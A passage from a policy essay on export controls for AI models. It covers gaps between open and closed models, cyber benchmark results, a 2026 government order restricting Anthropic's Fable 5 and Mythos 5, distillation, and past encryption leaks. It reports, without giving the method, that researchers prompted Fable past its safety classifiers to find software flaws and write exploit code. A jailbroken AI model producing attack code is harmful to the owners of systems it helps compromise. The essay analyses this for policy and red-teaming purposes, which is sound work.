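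OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability. The company also found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, and it released the weights.

The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open models, which might have improved too, so the study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. That makes the finding of a small marginal risk more convincing. However, the training data was limited and the tools were simple, so someone with better data might have got more out of gpt-oss. OpenAI was also judging a release it wanted to make. Wallace and colleagues also cautioned developers to consider absolute risk, since a series of small advances can add up.

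### US government tests of Chinese models

CAISI has no product to release, though its reports have a political audience because they compare American models with Chinese rivals. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it found that the model was the most capable from a Chinese developer but still behind the leading American models. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical report had suggested better performance, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

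The most detailed report is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. For the capability tests, it used versions of the American closed models without their providers' outer safeguards, such as filters that block requests. The tests therefore compared the models rather than the services built around them.

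CAISI combines results from many tests using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model that leads another by 400 points on the resulting scale has ten times the odds of solving a given task. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

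CAISI did not fine-tune any of the models or remove the refusals their developers had trained into them. This probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's cyber scores, because the model did not refuse any of ten exploit-development tasks. The biology results are much less useful for an availability finding, because CAISI measured whether models answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

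### Similar in science, different in hacking

The same report provides figures for a worked example. Suppose a rule exempts a closed model from export controls if an open model is equally capable, and Anthropic wants the exemption for Claude Opus 4.8. The regulator compares Opus 4.8 with GLM-5.2 and treats them as equally capable if Opus 4.8 leads by less than five points.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Opus 4.8 (closed) | Opus lead |
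| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | −0.5 |
| Average of five science and mathematics tests | 91.6 | 92.1 | 0.5 |
| Building software exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 16.7 |

Opus 4.8 would easily qualify on the science and mathematics average. But it scored nearly 1.8 times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets toward taking control using 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. That difference is far larger than the margin of error, which is about one point on each score.

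A regulator concerned about hacking has to apply the margin to the hacking test separately. Adding ExploitBench to the average as a sixth test of equal weight wouldn't be enough, because GLM-5.2 would average 79.9 and Opus 4.8 would average 83.1. Opus 4.8's 16.7-point lead in building exploits would shrink to about 3 points, and the model would still qualify. The 2025 rule would have used a similar aggregate to identify the best open model.

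The result in this example depends on which general benchmarks the regulator chooses. Opus 4.8 also led by 12 points on one software-engineering test and 19 on another, so an average that included them would have shown a larger difference. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks don't capture well.

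The regulator would still need to check whether fine-tuning or better tools could bring GLM-5.2 up to the level of Opus 4.8. The gpt-oss study gives some reason to expect only a small gain from fine-tuning, but it tested a weaker model a year earlier.

A new release can also change the comparison within weeks. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish. In a joint test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, much closer to Opus 4.8's 38.1 percent.

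That 32 percent consists of partial progress. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. For a regulator worried about finished attacks, the number of complete exploits is a better measure than the overall score.

Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one of ten attempts. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Comparing only the averages would miss that Kimi K3 could sometimes finish the attack on its own. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to weakly protected systems.

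### How many months open models trail closed ones

Evaluators often convert score differences into a time lag by asking how long ago the best closed model was only as good as the best open model is now. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months.

The second estimate depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark scores to see how much the rankings might vary by chance. It treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to exceed the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. A regulator who used the 5 percent rule would release some closed models from controls even though their supposed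 open equivalents were probably worse.

Estimated lags are mostly longer for cyber abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by 4 months on 70 short tasks and by just under 7 months on simulated networks. AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, based on a separate cyber index. Epoch AI built a cyber index in June 2026 from about 15 benchmarks, most of which tested how well models could construct exploits.

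| Estimate | Abilities tested | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| CAISI, April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 months |
| The Decoder, April 2026 | Cyber | About 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

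These figures don't form a trend, because the evaluators used different tests and models. Epoch warns that its general index may understate the gap, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. AISI's estimate probably overstates the gap slightly, because AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models.

A lag gives a rough idea of how long a control based on availability would last. If open models took six months to match a closed model's hacking ability, the government would have about six months before the exemption applied. BIS takes an average of 62 days to process a license application, so one application could use up a third of that time. AISI regards the interval as time for defenders to prepare. However, the average lag is a poor guide to any particular model. AISI stresses that its result doesn't predict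 whether open models will reproduce the large jumps in cyber ability that it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

### Having the file and being able to use it

Anyone with enough storage can download open weights, but running them requires more hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which occupy 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take at least 20 chips. Renting 20 would cost $80 an hour at the $4 hourly price per chip assumed for the *Deep Ignorance* example, which a criminal group could pay. A hobbyist could not run the model on a gaming computer at home, though a hosting company might offer access.

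Hardware is a temporary barrier for individuals. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year. The barrier is larger for a government that wants to run thousands of copies at once, and export controls on chips can raise it. For weights, the equivalent of the foreign availability quantity test would be how much computing power the users of concern can get.

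A large open model can be cheap to use once someone else has set up the hardware. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. In October 2026, Epoch reported using GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

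Skill is harder to express as a dollar cost. Epoch's researchers knew what to ask for and how to check the results, and the gpt-oss study assumed an attacker who could run a large training project. But one skilled person can do the work for many others. An availability finding should therefore specify who has access. If a foreign intelligence agency can already use a model but a lone amateur cannot, a control might be futile against the agency and still useful against the amateur.

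### Clauses about competitors in developers' safety policies

Some AI developers have given themselves a form of availability rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 version of its policy on severe risks, addresses the possibility that a rival might release a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but it must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also meet these conditions:

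- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival may be easy to meet. If the rival has published its weights, users can remove the safeguards, so almost any monitored service would be more protective. Much therefore depends on OpenAI's assessment of overall risk.

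The clause also doesn't require the rival's model to match OpenAI's. If a rival's model had barely reached High capability, OpenAI could consider weaker safeguards for a much stronger model in the same category. OpenAI could still decide against weakening them if doing so would raise overall risk, but it would have to compare the two models' abilities to find out. Even if OpenAI doesn't use the clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

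Other developers have reserved similar discretion. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Both companies have since revised these policies.

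OpenAI was still using its framework in September 2026, when it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). But it had announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and on September 28 it said it was working on a framework for its new safety practices during training (OpenAI, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). The rewrite could change the clause on competitors. The April 2025 wording of that clause covers both High and Critical models, so a rival's release could become a reason to relax safeguards even at Critical, the highest level of danger OpenAI recognizes.

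## Whether wide API access counts as public availability

When the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic replied that people could already get the same help from other models. One of its examples was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was open to any paying user but could not be downloaded. A rule based on availability would have to specify whether that kind of access counts as public availability.

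### What a user can obtain

Someone who has the weights has the model itself. Hosted access lets a customer use a model without having its weights. Someone who collects enough of the model's outputs, such as answers or computer programs, can train an imitation of the model on them, which is called distillation. The table shows what a person can do with the weights, hosted access or outputs. It leaves aside contracts and license terms, which someone intent on misuse would probably ignore.

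| | Weights | Hosted use | Outputs | Imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Run it without the provider | Yes, with enough hardware | No | Only if the output is a program | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Modify it | Yes | Only through the provider | Yes | Yes |
| Pass it on | Yes | Only by sharing or reselling access | Yes | Yes |
| Keep it after the provider withdraws | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

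Cutting off access to a model stops new outputs but does not remove the ones users already have. A shopkeeper who had Fable write a stock-keeping program on June 11 still had the program on June 13, but could no longer ask Fable to fix it. Anyone who had obtained working attack code would have kept it in the same way.

An imitation makes its owner as independent of the provider as the original weights would, but it may be a much weaker model. Making one also requires a model to start from, hardware and many outputs from the original, so few of a provider's customers could do it.

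### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange, blocked requests that looked like potentially harmful cybersecurity work, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, its invitation-only program for cyber defense. Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) that about 200 firms already had access to Mythos through the program.

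Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable so that it identified software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes the main requirement, which was that Anthropic obtain a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organization incorporated outside the United States.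 The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's staff in the United States.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a suit over it. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online.

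The two sides disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

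Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on June 26 Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

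The January 2000 encryption rule treated products on open sale more leniently than products for known customers. Commerce did the reverse in June 2026, when it cleared Mythos for named organizations five days before the public regained access to Fable, even though Mythos had fewer safeguards. In 2000, officials had little chance of controlling anonymous retail sales. In 2026, officials could end the public's access by writing to one company, so wide public use gave them no practical reason to be lenient.

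### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a license. Commerce had fairly regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick relied on a section about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

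Even if Commerce could control the models under those provisions, an export license requirement would cover customers' use of a model only if that use counts as exporting the model. This may depend on where the customer is.

When a customer is abroad, "export" usually means sending or taking an item out of the country. BIS defines the export of encryption software as an "actual shipment, transfer, or transmission" out of the United States, or a transfer to a foreign embassy or affiliate inside it. When someone in Paris uses Fable, a question goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the weights do not move.

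For a foreigner inside the United States, Commerce needed the idea of a "deemed export". Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* lists two ways in which a release can happen:

- a foreign person inspects an item, and the inspection reveals technology or source code that is subject to the EAR;
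- people exchange such technology or source code in speech or writing.

A Fable customer uses the running model but never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The customer is more like a foreign engineer who tours a factory and sees only the outside of a machine, which reveals little about how to build one. It would be a release if the host handed over the drawings. BIS said in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is having potential access to technology.

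Anthropic's employees are a different case because some of them work with the weights directly. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export controls, and BIS classed weights as technology when it wrote ECCN 4E091 in 2025. But a control on weights alone would not have applied to ordinary customers, and it might have kept some of the company's foreign researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government.

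#### BIS's earlier position on the cloud

Commerce's reading was also hard to reconcile with BIS's own advice. In January 2009 the agency concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly held that a company was not exporting a program by hosting it on a US server and letting foreigners use it remotely, so long as they could not download it and received no code, software license key or controlled technology.

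An ordinary API customer seems to meet those conditions. The customer's API key is a password for the service and does not unlock software on the customer's own machine.

The House of Representatives appears to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. Rozenshtein infers that the House thought the bill necessary because the rules had not traditionally covered software used over the internet. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already has.

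If giving someone access to a model counted as an export, companies that build on the model could become exporters too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a business might have to control automatic requests from its internal tools and software agents as well as direct logins. For example, a bank in Chicago that had connected Fable to its help desk might need a license before an employee on a work visa could use the help desk.

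#### Answers as exports

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which the export is the model's answer. The EAR defines technology as information necessary for purposes such as developing or using a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. An answer that explained how to build such software might therefore be controlled technology, and the provider does send the answer to the customer.

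This theory avoids the problem of release, but it fits the June order badly. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any kind of answer, or any controlled item that the answers would help make. Most of what Fable produced had nothing to do with cyberattacks. Commerce would have had to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest, which was the factual point in dispute. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has requested yet are at most potential access.

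#### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal platform on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR.

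Legion also argued that Fable and its outputs were "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from some controls. That protection is in a different statute from the one Commerce mainly relied on, so it would have helped Legion only if the court read it more broadly or the government turned to its sanctions powers instead.

The court never had to decide the question because Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce had already withdrawn the order without conceding that it lacked the authority, so it could try the same theory again. Under the existing texts, it would probably have trouble persuading a judge that an ordinary exchange with a chatbot releases the model.

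### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Five months later, BIS addressed remote access again, this time to computing hardware, in an interim final rule of November 16. The 2025 rule on weights had not restricted API access, and the November rule did not put models back on the control list. BIS issued it in response to companies in China and elsewhere that rent advanced American chips in third countries because they cannot import them.

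Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the center will provide large amounts of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country on a BIS list that includes China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation:

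- one Nvidia H200: about 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800 units
- threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800, or about 760 chips

The license still applies to a physical shipment, but whether the exporter needs one depends on what the foreign company does over the internet. BIS therefore did not have to declare that renting a chip exports it. Wiley judges that the rule "materially narrows" the old exemption for cloud computing without overturning it entirely.

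The rule also shows how renting chips differs from using a hosted model. A company that rents 1,000 chips can train its own model on them and keep the weights when the lease ends, while a company that pays to use Claude receives only its answers.

### Distillation

A customer who collects enough of a model's answers might still be able to reproduce something like the model. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have used distillation to extract abilities from its models. The Harvard Law Review predicts that Commerce will argue that this risk makes API access equivalent to a release.

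The strength of that argument depends on how much ability carries over, which neither side in the June dispute quantified. Lutnick gave no reasons, and Anthropic did not discuss distillation in its two public statements about the order. According to one report, officials acted partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. But the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue, as Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*.

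Fable's safeguards would have made its hacking skills harder to copy, because a laboratory that asked for attacks would mostly have received answers from Opus 4.8, a weaker model that the order did not cover. The laboratory could still have trained its own model on Fable's answers to ordinary programming requests, which draw on many of the same skills. Mythos would have been a better model to copy, but only invited organizations had access to it.

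A provider also has some chance of noticing a distillation campaign. Suppose a laboratory wants a billion tokens of answers and the provider limits each account to five million a day. One account would need 200 days, but 200 accounts could finish in a day if the provider did not realize they were linked. Anthropic required customers to let it keep Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate bypasses. Those records might also help it trace a distillation campaign, though by then the laboratory would have the answers.

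Ordinary software raises a comparable problem. The definition of a deemed export leaves out compiled object code, although a skilled engineer can sometimes laboriously work backward from it to something like the source code. Harvard Law Review argues that model access should likewise not count as a release just because distillation is possible. The comparison is fair as a reading of the existing rules, but it is less persuasive as policy because a laboratory can automate distillation and may end up with a useful model even if the copy is poor.

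The 2025 rule addressed distillation by counting a closed model's training computation toward some of the models trained on its outputs. A distilled model could then need its own export license, while customers could still use the original. This targets the model that people can copy and keep, but it would do little about a foreign laboratory that had distilled an American model in secret and did not intend to apply for a license.

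### If access is an export, is a popular model published?

If a court accepted Commerce's view that answering a foreigner's prompt exports the model, Anthropic might reply that it had published Fable by offering it to the whole world. Publication would take the model outside the EAR. Harvard Law Review calls this defense plausible and describes the exception as covering software that a company has widely disseminated.

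The regulation gives this argument some support. Its examples of publication (eCFR) include subscriptions available to anyone who wants the material, and Fable was available by subscription. BIS also explained in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that copyright does not count as a restriction on further dissemination, so a company can publish something and still own it.

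Publication depends on whether the public can get and spread the item itself, so hosted access to a model does not publish its weights, however many people use it. A journal subscriber receives the articles, but a Fable subscriber receives only answers and cannot pass on the weights, because Anthropic never hands them over. The case would be clearer still for Mythos, since the public could not subscribe to it.

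Treating API access as publication of the weights would have odd results. Anthropic launched Fable on a Tuesday and Lutnick's letter arrived that Friday, so his order would have been void before he signed it. The weights would also no longer have been subject to the EAR, so Anthropic could have sold them privately to a buyer in almost any country, even though the public had never seen them. Any developer could end the control on a secret model by briefly offering it online.

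Commerce could therefore hold, without contradicting itself, that access is a release and that wide access is not publication. It would still have to explain what access releases. If Commerce says that customers can reconstruct the model from its outputs, then a service open to everyone gives the public the means to do so, and customers can post those outputs wherever they like. The more the outputs reveal about the model, the stronger both Commerce's case that access is a release and Anthropic's claim to have published something.

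Posting a model's unclassified output on an open website generally takes that output outside the EAR, but it does not change the status of the weights that produced it.

### Withdrawing a model from everyone

In the June shutdown, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to Fable within hours, including people who had paid for it. A company that had sold a million boxed copies of an encryption program in 2000 could have stopped selling it, but the copies already sold would have kept working.

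The provider can also change the product that customers already use. While Fable was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and said that it worked in more than 99 percent of cases. Every customer got the new safeguard when access returned, whether they wanted it or not. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often, so some customers got worse service. Developers who have published their weights can release a safer version, but users can keep running the old one.

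However, withdrawing the model also cut off Americans. Commerce had restricted access only for foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. A provider that checked identity documents in advance could comply while cutting off fewer Americans, but its service would be less open. It still could not recover answers that users had saved or models they had trained to imitate the original.

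This power to withdraw access weakens the comparison between hosted models and mass-market encryption, although a hosted model closely resembles retail software on the retail conditions alone. The government relaxed control of retail encryption partly because sellers could not screen buyers or get copies back. The provider of a hosted model can cut off a buyer at any time, so a government has less reason to give up control because the model is widely sold.

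### Hosted models as evidence of availability

Even if using a model does not export it, wide access could still affect whether a control is worthwhile. Anthropic tested whether other models could repeat what Fable had done in Amazon's report, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than Fable.

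In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Commerce on June 18 whether other public models, "including open weight models", had the same or a similar capability, and whether the department had tested them all against one standard.

Hoefer calls Anthropic's position an incremental-risk argument, under which a control makes sense only if the model adds something an adversary cannot get elsewhere. This is the same as marginal-risk reasoning. The evidence for Anthropic's position was good, but it covered only what the Amazon researchers had extracted. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. Someone who removed all of Fable's safeguards would presumably have had that ability too, and no public model could have replaced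 it. Anthropic said no tester had found such a general bypass.

Anthropic has since proposed its own availability test. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. A jailbreak would score low on "capability gain" if widely available tools, including weaker AI models, could do what the jailbroken model does. The draft does not distinguish between tools that people can download and services that a provider can switch off.

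That distinction matters because most of the models in Anthropic's comparison were closed American ones. While they stayed online, removing Fable denied an attacker very little. But the government could have restricted them with more letters like the one it sent to Anthropic. In late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the administration's request. The availability of hosted American models therefore depends partly on what the government allows, and an exemption based on their availability should lapse if they go offline. Neither the developer nor the government can recall published weights.

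A foreign company's API is a stronger example. If a Chinese company offered a hosted model as good as Fable and kept the weights secret, the US government could not shut it off, and a criminal in Brazil might find it an adequate substitute. An intelligence agency might reject it because the provider could read its prompts and the Chinese government could end the service. The legal test for foreign availability already includes service life and maintainability as well as performance, and a hosted model is less dependable in those respects than downloaded weights.

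A regulator could deal with this by comparing hosted models with hosted models and weights with weights. An equivalent hosted model would be a reason not to restrict another hosted model for as long as both stayed online. It would not be a reason to let a developer export weights, because the buyer could strip out the safeguards, run the model in private and keep it permanently, none of which the hosted rival allows. Availability would justify lifting controls on one model's weights only if the people the government is worried about could get the weights of another.

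## Leaks and early releases as ways to end control

If publishing a model's weights ends the control on them, anyone who holds the weights can end it by posting them online. That could be the developer, an employee, a customer or a thief. Only the developer gives up sales by posting them, so a rule that deters one of these holders may have no effect on the rest.

### When publishing pays

A developer whose model needs an export license can apply for one or publish the weights. Publishing pays when K is greater than L:

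- K: the sales the developer expects to lose to delays and refusals if it stays closed
- L: the sales it expects to lose by giving the weights away

Suppose a model will sell for one year and could earn $100 million abroad. Suppose also that BIS takes 62 days to decide, its average in 2025, and that the chance of refusal is one in five.

- refusal: 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million
- delay: 0.8 × $100 million × 62 ÷ 365, or about $14 million
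- K: about $34 million

L depends on how the developer makes its money:

| | Large developer | Small developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales at home | $300 million | $20 million |
| Sales abroad | $100 million | $100 million |
| Share lost by publishing | 40% | 25% |
| L | $160 million | $30 million |
| K | $34 million | $34 million |
| Cheaper choice | Apply for a license | Publish |

The small developer loses a smaller share because it mostly sells hosting and support, which many customers would still buy. Its choice is close. If BIS decided in 30 days, K would fall to about $27 million and the company would do better to apply.

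The June 2026 order made K much larger for Anthropic, which had to switch off Fable at home as well as abroad. Publishing Fable's weights would probably have taken them outside the EAR, but it would also have given away one of the company's most valuable products. Anthropic kept the weights and began restoring public access in less than three weeks.

Restrictions can also reduce L, because a closed developer that is already losing customers to open models has fewer sales left to lose by publishing. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration's limits on advanced US models were increasing business interest in open ones.

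#### Freeing a rival's model

Under the floating threshold in the 2025 rule, one company's release could also end controls on its rivals' closed models. Suppose six large developers have similar models and each faces the $34 million licensing cost. A release by any one of them would save the group $204 million. But the releasing company would lose $160 million and save only its own $34 million, so each would rather wait for another to go first. The rivals might not welcome the release, because they would have to compete with a free model.

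A company has a stronger motive to release a model if doing so also frees another of its models from control. Normally it would have to release a model trained with at least as much computation as the one it wanted to keep closed. A company with secret training methods could release a smaller one, because the floating limit, X, was based on the computation others would need to match the released model with published methods. If the company's methods were twice as efficient as the published ones, it could release a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and raise X to 4 × 10²⁶. It could then export, without a license, a considerably more capable closed model trained with 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

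### PGP and the Senate bill of 1991

In 1991 the US Senate was considering S. 266, an anti-crime bill. A non-binding sentence in the bill urged makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read messages when authorized by law. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, responded by finishing an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). According to *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (Zimmermann, 2001), he sent it to two friends on June 5 to upload. One posted it to a network used by political activists around the world, and the other posted it to an internet newsgroup for source code and to bulletin boards around the country.

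Zimmermann testified in a 1996 court statement, *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, that he released PGP when he did because he wanted Americans to have cryptography before using it became illegal, and that he gave it away "to inoculate the body politic". Brookings' *How Joe Biden accidentally helped us all e-mail in private* quotes him as recalling that "we knew we had to change the facts on the ground".

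It is less clear whether Zimmermann meant PGP to go abroad. During the criminal investigation that followed, his lawyer wrote that he had intended it for US citizens (Dubois, in *Dubois' correspondence*). In 2001 Zimmermann recalled asking for a "US only" tag on the newsgroup posting, thinking it would control where the posting went, though it was only advisory. But he later wrote that he had wanted PGP to spread worldwide and could not admit it during the investigation, because that would have helped the prosecutor prove intent (Zimmermann, 2021, *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*). This gave him good reason to be guarded in the 1990s, but the tag is hard to explain if he was already trying to send PGP abroad in June 1991. He may have come to want worldwide use after he saw it happening.

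When Zimmermann released PGP, encryption was still on the munitions list and no availability rule applied to it, so the release could not trigger an exemption. He was trying to release the program before a possible law on domestic use of encryption. The US Customs Service investigated him for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without an indictment.

The release still made the export control less effective. According to Garfinkel's *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann*, the first version included an insecure cipher that Zimmermann had designed. Because the source code was public, an international group of programmers could replace the cipher, and they released a much better version in September 1992. A retired NSA official later told Zimmermann that the agency had worried the code would teach many people to write strong encryption software.

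### The RC4 posting of 1994

RC4 was one of the two algorithms in the 1992 arrangement for mass-market software. RSA Data Security kept the algorithm's design a trade secret. In September 1994 someone used an anonymous remailer, which hides a message's sender, to post source code for RC4 to a mailing list of cryptographers and then to a newsgroup. Programmers tested the code and found it compatible with the real product.

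Nobody established who exposed RC4 or how. King concluded in a *Wall Street Journal* report, *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat* (1994), that someone had apparently broken a nondisclosure agreement. The programmer John Gilmore, in *RC4* (1994), thought it more likely that someone had worked backward from a program on sale. RSA had marketed RC4 as exportable, so copies were in countries all over the world. If Gilmore was right, retail sale under the 1992 arrangement had made the secret available to anyone with enough skill to extract it.

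The arrangement was partly an availability rule, since it favored software sold at retail. But it also limited the algorithm and key length, and publishing RC4 did not relax either limit. *DDJ article on RC4* (1994), an editorial by Jonathan Erickson of the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, raised the possibility that the State Department might instead withdraw the favorable treatment because RC4 was no longer secret. Two years later, however, the government still kept RC4 in its fast review track. There is no evidence that the poster was trying to change the export rules, and the posting did not change them.

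### Source code in printed books

The people who exported PGP as printed books deliberately used a legal distinction. Zimmermann wanted to publish every line of the program in a font that a scanner could read, and Garfinkel, who knew him, attributed this to a wish to "thumb his nose" at the export laws. In January 1995, MIT Press asked the State Department to confirm that the book was outside its controls. MIT Press published the book that March without an answer, and the department still had not replied when Zimmermann gave his court statement the following year. He had heard informally that State, Commerce and the NSA could not agree.

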